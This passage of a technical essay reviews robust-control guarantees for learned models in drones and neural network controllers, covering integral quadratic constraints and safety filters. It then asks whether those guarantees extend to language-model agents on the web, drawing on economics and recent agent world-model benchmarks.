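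The cap also affects accuracy. With a cap of 0.5, the average error was 0.71 centimetres on flat ground and 0.63 beside the slope. With a cap of 1, it was 0.37 and 1.53, and with a cap of 2, it was 1.43 and 2.59. Several of these averages have a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

### Wind and other drones

Researchers who train a drone's network in advance cannot know what wind it will fly in. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a network to learn a small set of force patterns that occur in every wind. In flight, the controller adjusts only the weights used to add these patterns together. Changing the whole network in flight would be too slow and could produce outputs that destabilise the drone. Adjusting only a few weights allowed the researchers to prove that the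 tracking error shrinks exponentially to a bounded level.

The network was trained on 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second and tested on a figure-eight course in winds twice as strong. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres.

| Wind (m/s) | Nonlinear controller | Adaptive, without learned patterns | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
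| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 |

Most of the improvement over the nonlinear controller came from adaptation, but the learned patterns helped at every wind speed. Patterns learned on a different drone worked nearly as well.

Drones also disturb one another through the air they push down. Shi (2023), in *Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments*, describes Neural-Swarm, which learned the resulting forces and flew 16 drones with vertical gaps as small as 24 centimetres. Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, let the learned force depend only on the drones' positions and velocities. Because the force doesn't depend on thrust, the controller can solve for thrust directly, without Neural Lander's inner loop. They also start from a simple physical model of the downward airflow,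 so the network has less to learn. With under 30 seconds of training data, two drones followed their paths with 31% less error than with a controller that ignored the airflow. The method matched a model predictive controller that needed about 20 times as much computation.

Limits on the Lipschitz constant remain in use. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) trains a residual for a drone and penalises large matrix gains, which discourages a high Lipschitz constant but does not cap it. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds a residual to the same kind of known equations and keeps training it during flight.

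### Integral quadratic constraints

A Lipschitz cap reduces a network to one number, so an analysis based on it alone can be as cautious as any other small-gain test. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, gave a general way to use more information. An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality that the input *v* and output *u* of an uncertain component always satisfy:

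$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{pmatrix}\hat v\\ \hat u\end{pmatrix}^{*}\Pi(j\omega)\begin{pmatrix}\hat v\\ \hat u\end{pmatrix}d\omega \;\ge\; 0$$

The hats denote the signals' frequency content, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The matrix Π expresses a known fact about the component. If Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inequality means that the output never has more energy than the input. Under mild conditions, the loop is stable if the known part *G* satisfies the opposite inequality at every frequency:

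$$\begin{pmatrix}G\\ 1\end{pmatrix}^{*}\Pi\begin{pmatrix}G\\ 1\end{pmatrix} < 0$$

For the Π just described, this becomes |*G*|² − 1 < 0, which is the small gain theorem.

Megretski and Rantzer show how much a guarantee improves with additional facts, using a feedback loop whose actuator has a fixed maximum output. They measure the improvement by the highest feedback gain at which the guarantee still holds.

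| What the analysis uses about the actuator limit | Guaranteed stable up to a gain of |
|---|---|
| The output is never larger than the input | 1.37 |
| It also lies between zero and the input | 8.12 |
| The rule also stays the same over time | 8.90 |
| The rule is also symmetric and never decreasing | No limit |

The first row holds even if the loop contains an unknown delay of any length, while the others assume no delay. As with μ, the engineer gains by excluding errors that cannot occur. The method is also exact in a similar sense. If no combination of the listed inequalities proves stability, some component that satisfies all of them destabilises the loop. The real component may still be harmless, but the engineer needs another fact about it to prove stability.

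### A neuron as a block in the loop

Neurons fit this scheme well. In most common networks, a neuron's output rises with its input, but never faster than the input. If two runs of the system differ by δ*z* at a neuron's input and by δ*w* at its output, then δ*w* lies between 0 and δ*z*, so

$$\delta w\,(\delta z - \delta w) \ge 0$$

Consider an invented loop with one state and one such neuron, *x*′ = 0.9*x* − *w*, in which the neuron receives *x*. Without the neuron, the plant amplifies a constant input tenfold, and the neuron's gain can be 1. Their product is 10, so the small gain test fails. But for any two runs,

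$$(\delta x')^2 - (\delta x)^2 + 1.8\,\delta w(\delta x-\delta w) = -0.19\,(\delta x)^2 - 0.8\,(\delta w)^2$$

The term with 1.8 is never negative, so the squared difference between any two runs shrinks by at least 19% per step, and the runs converge. For a larger network, a computer uses a convex search to find a suitable weight for each neuron's inequality, in place of the 1.8, together with a quadratic measure of distance between states. Further inequalities can describe an unmodelled delay or a weak actuator in the same loop.

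### How large the certified systems are

An early example, *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), certified the stability of an inverted pendulum with two state variables, controlled by a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons. The certificate covers only a region around the upright position, where the angle stays below 0.73 radians (42 degrees).

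The main obstacle since then has been the number of neurons, because each one adds a row to the matrices in the search. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) ran the full test on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The test handled 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers. They then analyzed only the last two layers in detail and used a fast estimate of how strongly the earlier layers can respond. With this method, the size of the main calculation does not depend on the number of layers, and it worked for 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons.

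The table gives the best (lowest) upper limit that each method could prove on how strongly a difference in disturbances affects the output.

| Plant | Network | Small gain | New method | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 layers of 50 | 7.40 | 6.51 | 6.48 |
| One state | 5,000 layers of 50 | 7.61 | 6.92 | Out of memory |
| Five states | 20 layers of 50 | 9.82 | 7.91 | 7.76 |
| Five states | 5,000 layers of 50 | 10.29 | 7.72 | Out of memory |
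| Docking spacecraft, four states | Two layers of 256, two outputs | 1.79 | 1.23 | 1.15 |

For the spacecraft, the network adds a correction to an LQR controller, and each of the two thrust channels may be up to 5% too strong or too weak. All these plants are linear apart from the network and the uncertain block. Progress has therefore been in handling larger networks, while the physical systems remain small.

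The inequalities also describe many functions other than the actual network, which makes the analysis less accurate. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) use them only for the unknown parts of the plant. During training, their program searches for states and disturbances that violate the certificate, and adjusts both the controller and the certificate to remove the violations. A branch-and-bound program then checks the exact equations of the plant and network over a whole region. In their two examples, the certified region was up to 78 times larger in volume than one from a method that uses inequalities throughout.

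Other work covers more types of networks and tasks. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) derives stability certificates for networks whose neurons feed back into one another. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses the inequalities to design a controller as well as check one, though this introduces some conservatism.

### Gaussian processes and the price of an error bar

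A designer who needs an error bound that depends on the state can learn the residual with a Gaussian process instead of a network. It predicts a value at each state *x* and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. If the measurements contain no noise, the real residual *f* satisfies

$$|f(x) - \text{prediction}(x)| \le B\,\sigma(x)$$

*B* is an upper limit on a norm of *f*. This norm is large if *f* has large values or changes abruptly. If the measurements are noisy, the multiplier is larger and the bound holds with a chosen probability.

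Suppose *B* is 2 newtons, the designer uses the common squared-exponential kernel with a maximum σ of 1, and there is one exact measurement. The kernel has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the force may change substantially. The error is at most 0.2 newtons at a tenth of a length scale from the measurement, and at most 1.6 newtons at one length scale. At three length scales the bound is almost 2 newtons, so the measurement barely helps.

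The designer has to supply both *B* and the length scale. Measurements cannot establish them, because the force might spike between two recorded states. The ε in the Neural Lander proof has the same problem, although here the bound at least widens away from the data. Using a Gaussian process does not by itself provide a guarantee. O'Connell and colleagues mention an earlier drone controller that modelled aerodynamics with one but had no theoretical guarantees and could not adapt to changing wind.

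The number of measurements the method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in a latent space, and the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. If each extra variable requires ten times as many measurements, going from three variables to six makes the calculation take a billion times as long. Approximations are much faster, but they introduce errors that the bound must also include.

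### Safety filters with a known state

An error bound of this kind can go directly into a safety filter. Suppose a robot is a distance *x* from a wall and moves at its commanded velocity *u* plus a disturbance. The learned model predicts the disturbance as *d̂*, with an error of at most ε. Positive velocities lead away from the wall. The filter accepts a command if

$$u + \hat d - \varepsilon \ge -\alpha x$$

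and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The real distance then shrinks no faster than at the rate α*x*, so it never reaches zero.

With α = 1 per second, *d̂* = 0 and ε = 0.2 metres per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.8 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it has to stop at 20 centimetres. If it enters a region without data and ε rises to 2, it has to stop 2 metres from the wall and must back away if it is any closer. If its motors cannot move it back fast enough, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee is lost. The proof assumes that the filter reacts continuously, so a real filter needs an extra margin for the time between commands.

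Finding a suitable condition is harder for a machine with momentum, because it may already be too late to brake. One general method divides the state space into a grid and calculates the cells from which the worst disturbance can force a collision. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a drone has twelve variables for its position, orientation and their rates of change. Engineers therefore split the problem into smaller parts or derive a condition by hand. Latent safety filters such as LUCID replace the grid with a trained critic, but the guarantee then depends on the critic's training.

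### Contact, soft objects and cameras

The smoothness assumptions fail when a robot touches something. If a gripper meets a hard surface and the force jumps by 5 newtons, any continuous prediction is wrong by at least 2.5 newtons on one side of the jump. A lower Lipschitz cap spreads the error over a wider region. A function with a jump also has no finite *B* for the usual smooth kernels. The Neural-ESO proof doesn't hold at the moment of contact either, because it assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. An engineer can write separate equations for contact and free motion, but then has to know where contact begins.

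The physics of cloth, dough or a fried egg may be well understood, but the object's shape takes many numbers to describe and its stiffness is usually unknown. Learning a residual helps little if the designer has no small set of variables for describing the known part of the dynamics.

These methods also rely on a direct measurement of the state, which cameras on the robot don't provide. Shi and colleagues tracked their drone with 17 motion-capture cameras. When O'Connell and colleagues flew outdoors with satellite positioning, in a breeze of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the error in a similar wind indoors. A robot that infers its position from images also needs a bound on the error in that inference. Integral quadratic constraints could cover the network that processes the image, but a guarantee would also have to cover how the image depends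 on the robot's position, lighting, textures and whatever blocks the view.

Hou and colleagues' definition of a world model includes models that predict physical variables, but they observe that most practical models in robotics predict video. They want such a model to be consistent over time, respond faithfully to actions, be physically plausible and remain stable over long predictions, but none of these qualities is a bound on error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* comes closer by recommending a check that errors stay bounded over the planning horizon. For a video model, designers can check this only on the rollouts they test.

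## Do these lessons reach agents in open-ended settings?

A drone's learned model predicts a force in newtons, but an agent that books a hotel or repairs a program has to predict what a web page, a file system or another person will do next. Most such agents use a large language model, which receives a task in words, issues clicks or commands and reads the results. Their world models are usually language models too, and predict the next page or message as text.

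In *Small World Models*, Recht calls the assumption that a system is reasonably reliable and reasonably simple the backbone of control engineering. The guarantees for linear loops, decision processes and safety filters depend on some combination of four more specific assumptions: distances between states are meaningful, the set of possible errors stays fixed, disturbances have a known limit, and feedback arrives before the harm is done.

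### Distances, disturbances and feedback

The error in a robot arm's predicted stopping position is a distance, but a wrongly predicted message has no such natural measure of error. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-4-31B, a Google language model, predict the next message in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Only 2.7% of its predictions exactly matched the real message, but they scored 38 out of 100 for shared words and 70 for similar meaning. Any of these figures could serve as the size of the model error, yet the agent's next action may depend on a single word, such as "open" or "closed" in a description of the fridge.

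*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces a language model that simulates terminals, phones, websites and other software, and scores its predictions against written rules. File contents must match exactly, the version of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible, and a process number only has to be valid. These rules are sensible, but the small gain theorem can't be applied to the resulting score out of 100, because the theorem multiplies gains, which measure how much each part of a loop amplifies a signal.

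Disturbance limits are just as hard to supply. An engineer can look up the strongest gust a drone will meet, but nobody can state the largest change a shop might make to its checkout page, or the worst thing a stranger's email might contain. Sometimes the engineer can limit the consequences instead. A payment card with a $50 limit caps the agent's spending however the checkout page changes.

Whether feedback comes in time depends on the action. An agent that edits a file under version control can restore the old version, but replanning can't undo an email that sent a customer list to the wrong person. Feedback may also fail. *WebFovea* (2026) describes agents on live websites that retyped text because it had never reached the page, or abandoned an action that had worked. In one task, the model made up a series of steps in a single reply and submitted its answer at step 1, without taking any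 measurement.

### When the error depends on the policy

The remaining premise, a fixed error set, fails when a change in policy changes how people behave. Robert Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* that, for this reason, a model fitted to people's past behaviour can mislead a government that wants to change its policy.

Suppose that in an invented economy, unemployment in percent is

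$$u = 5 - (\pi - \pi^e)$$

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. Inflation has varied a little around 2% for years, so people expect 2%, and a statistician who knows nothing about expectations finds that *u* = 7 − π fits the data perfectly. According to this model, raising inflation to 4% would cut unemployment to 3%. It does so for a year. Then people come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%. Refitting the model every year doesn't help, because keeping unemployment at 3% now takes inflation of 6%, then 8%, and so on without limit.

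A control engineer could treat people who react to each action as part of the plant. People who react to the rule they expect the government to follow are harder to handle, because changing the controller then changes the plant. An error bound measured under the old policy is close to zero here, but it is almost useless for predicting the error under the new one. A robust design would still work if its uncertainty set covered the response to every policy under consideration, but nobody can determine from the recordings how large that set has to be. Lucas's remedy again relies on structure, which he took from theory. He proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving their behaviour from it.

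Agents on the web face the same problem. Sites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep automated visitors out, so recordings of human visitors may show few of the obstacles an agent will meet. A shop may raise its prices once it recognises a bot that always accepts the first offer. Zidan and colleagues list this kind of reflexivity among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in finance.

### A penalty for doubting the model

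Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics, notably in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001). Their decision-maker has a model *p* but suspects that it is wrong. An imaginary adversary may replace it with any other distribution *q*, at a price:

$$\max_a \; \min_q \; \Bigl[\, E_q\,U(a) + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Bigr]$$

Here *U*(*a*) is the payoff of action *a*, *E_q* is the average under *q*, and KL is the relative entropy, the same divergence that LUCID uses. A small θ makes distortion cheap, so it expresses strong doubt. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to *e*^(−*U*/θ), which makes bad outcomes more likely, and the action is then worth

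$$-\theta \log E_p\, e^{-U/\theta}$$

Suppose a risky plan pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while a safe plan always pays 8. Someone who trusts the model takes the risky plan, which is worth 9 on average. With θ = 20, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 10% to 15%, and the risky plan is still worth 8.7. With θ = 5, the probability of failure rises to 45%, the risky plan is worth 7.5, and the decision-maker chooses the safe one. In linear problems with quadratic costs, the worst case becomes infinitely bad if θ falls below a certain value, which corresponds to the smallest peak gain that H-infinity design can achieve.

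Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily a statistician with the available data could tell the adversary's model from the original. There is no need to guard against a distortion that the statistician would already have detected. This test suits open-ended settings better than a ball of states does, because it needs only probabilities, which language models produce, and no distance between outcomes.

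The relative-entropy penalty also has weaknesses in open-ended settings. The adversary cannot make an outcome possible if the model gives it zero probability, however bad that outcome would be. Relative entropy also counts differences in wording. If the model expects "Order placed" and "Thank you for your order" with equal probability and the shop always writes the first, the divergence is 0.69. Raising the risky plan's probability of failure from 10% to 45% gives a divergence of only 0.41. And if people respond to the policy, a θ chosen from old data may allow too little distortion.

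### How accurate are the predictions over several steps?

Most published tests score one step at a time. On the benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the best model averaged 58.7 out of 100. No model scored above 38 on predicting web search results, which depend on constantly changing content.

*PAN 2* (2026) tests a world model that simulates multi-step plans as video. The model simulated 75.1% of steps successfully, but far fewer whole plans, because a plan counts only if every step succeeds. If the steps were independent, it would simulate about 24% of five-step plans and 6% of ten-step plans successfully, and it would need 93% accuracy per step to get half of all ten-step plans right. The test checks whether the model can simulate a plan that works. A cautious planner needs faithful simulations of failures at least as much, but *PAN 2* leaves testing those to future work.

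Model errors do not always spoil a long plan. The learned model in *One Life to Learn* (2025) consists of symbolic rules. In each of three scenarios, it ranked a good plan above a bad one, although the plans averaged about 18 steps. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

### Does planning on the predictions help?

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that proposed an action, received a forecast from a separately trained model and could then revise the action. They varied how far ahead the forecast extended. The tests used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites.

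| Forecast the agent receives | Success, ScienceWorld | Success, WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Everything up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Whole remaining task | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Warnings of pitfalls only | 78.9% | 80.4% |

On the websites, the first four rows differ by at most about five tasks, so only the last row stands out. The model in that row produces output only when it predicts that the action will lead to failure. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of successful and failed runs, and then directly on whether the agent completed its task, so better prediction may not account for the whole gain.

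*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) also trains a world model to help choose actions rather than to reproduce the page. During training, another language model reads the predicted description and has to tell the page the action actually produced from one that a different action would have produced. Using these descriptions to choose actions raised success on WebArena-Lite from 21.8% to 28.5%, or from 36 tasks to 47, a difference that could still be due to chance.

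Other results are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini with two styles of agent in two text environments. Two earlier kinds of world model each lowered its success in all four combinations of agent and environment. Their own system, which stores past outcomes and withholds low-confidence forecasts, raised success in two combinations and lowered it in the other two, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. The same system helped a weaker model in all four combinations.

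Bad forecasts do not explain all of this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents working on interactive tasks an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. Outside the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly ever used it, and others misread its results. Newer models may handle such a tool better.

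Training an agent to predict can also help for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model in ALFWorld. They rewarded some copies for predicting the next message, rewarded others for predicting the wrong message, and used a coin flip to decide the reward for the rest.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed on one attempt |
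|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True next messages | 57% | 37% |
| Wrong next messages | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

Training on wrong messages made the model's predictions worse but tripled its success rate. All the trained agents compared more actions before choosing and spent less time repeating themselves. These figures are for agents that could pick from a list of allowed actions. When agents had to write the action themselves, those trained on true messages completed 9% of tasks, while those trained on wrong messages completed 15%. Che and colleagues used a model with only 7 billion parameters, but their controls would be worth adding to any study that attributes a gain to better prediction.

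Planning on predicted outcomes sometimes helps language-model agents, mostly when the forecast is selective or the agent is weak. The evidence comes largely from text games and copies of websites, where mistakes do little harm.

### The driver and the engineer

*The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues, 2020) suggests a division of labour between reinforcement learning and robust control. It compares reinforcement learning to a racing driver, who gets the most out of a car, and robust control to the engineer, who designs the car and works out why it handles badly.

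Their example is a plant with two variables that receive the same command. Without a command, one grows by a fraction α per step and the other keeps its value. If α is zero, both respond identically, so no command can change the difference between them, and noise makes that difference wander further and further. With α = 0.02, control is possible but poor, and the lowest achievable loss is roughly ten times that at α = 0.6.

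A trial-and-error method came close to this best cost, but someone looking at the result could not tell that the plant was at fault and might go on adjusting the algorithm. A fitted model can reveal the problem, given enough data. With little data, many of the controllers designed from the model made the real plant unstable, and most of these had predicted costs below the best that any controller could achieve. Choosing the controller with the lowest predicted cost would therefore have favoured those that made the plant unstable.

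Fixing such a plant requires a second actuator, which no driver can supply. For a software agent, the equivalent is an undo function, a spending limit or a test copy of the database. This part of the analogy carries over well because the remedy doesn't require a model of the error.

Recht is more sceptical of theory. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht argues that robustness ultimately comes from "engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", through years of simulation and pilot programs. *Reticulating Splines* describes how software developers deploy a system, see what fails, add the failure to the simulator and try again. Recht concedes that this method has worked well so far. But it depends on surviving the failures, and fixing one does not limit how severe the next can be.

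### The case from scale

Recht also describes, as a critic, the expectation in AI that systems will become more robust as they become more capable. The best argument for this expectation is that engineers need uncertainty sets because they have to design for conditions they have not seen. Training a model on enough varied experience covers most of those conditions, or similar ones. The model can also use recent events to identify the current conditions, instead of guarding against all of them at once.

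The results in *Qwen-AgentWorld* support this view, though the paper is not about robust control. The Qwen team collected more than 10 million records of interaction with software. In one experiment, they used only terminal commands in the final stage of a model's training, and its predictions also improved by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5 on tool calls. They take this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond to actions.

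The simulator can also create difficulties on request, for example by returning incomplete search results so that the agent has to look further. Agents trained this way scored 50.3% on a search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The team also cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model.

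This argument is serious, and it may be enough for everyday tasks. Hand-written error sets for web pages do not exist, and broad training demonstrably helps. But the scores are averages, so they are little guide to the rare page on which the model is badly wrong. As with domain randomisation, somebody has to think of the problems to simulate. The theorem assumes the agent is already competent, so it cannot establish competence in new conditions. More data solves Lucas's problem only if the data include changes of policy and people's responses to them.

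The Qwen team also reasons that an agent that can predict feedback should in principle do at least as well as one that can't, presumably because it can ignore its predictions. Qian and colleagues found that many agents did worse in practice.

### Habits without theorems

Several working habits survive the loss of the premises, although the numbers attached to them do not.

The lesson of making short commitments carries over to open-ended settings. The formula for the safe horizon requires a worst-case error δ, which nobody can supply for the web, but a designer can find a suitable length by trying several. Forecasts up to the next subgoal did at least as well as forecasts of the whole task.

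Frequent measurement makes bad forecasts less harmful. When Zhang and colleagues erased their world model's memory before each run in ScienceWorld, the share of exact predictions fell from 52% to 21%. Erasing it before each task lowered the agents' success rate by only about one percentage point. The agents saw the actual result of each action and could correct themselves. They also had five attempts at each task and kept the memory between attempts.

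That tolerance disappears when an action can't be undone. Designers can therefore let an agent act freely where it can undo the result, and require a test run or a person's approval before it pays, deletes or sends anything. This restores the premise that feedback arrives before the harm, at least for actions someone has correctly classified as reversible or irreversible.

Tests have to run in the closed loop, with the agent acting on the forecasts. A test of prediction alone would have rejected the model that Che and colleagues trained on wrong messages and given a perfect score to the exact copy that made other agents perform worse.

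Of the theorems, conformal prediction comes closest to applying in open-ended settings, because it works with any score and needs no physical distance. A designer could use it to estimate how often predictions fall below a given quality on tasks like the recorded ones, but not after the website or the agent's policy changes. The small gain theorem, μ and the ν-gap need signals with a size, so they apply only to parts of a system that have such signals, such as the motors of a robot that follows a language model's instructions.

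The counterexamples from robust control carry over to open-ended settings better than the guarantees do. Recht points out in *Structured Uncertainties* that if a robustness problem appears in a simple linear system, we shouldn't expect a harder nonlinear one to be free of it. Doyle's regulator failed when one number in an otherwise accurate model was off by 6%, and the designer of a web agent has no reason to expect it to tolerate more error until they've tested it.
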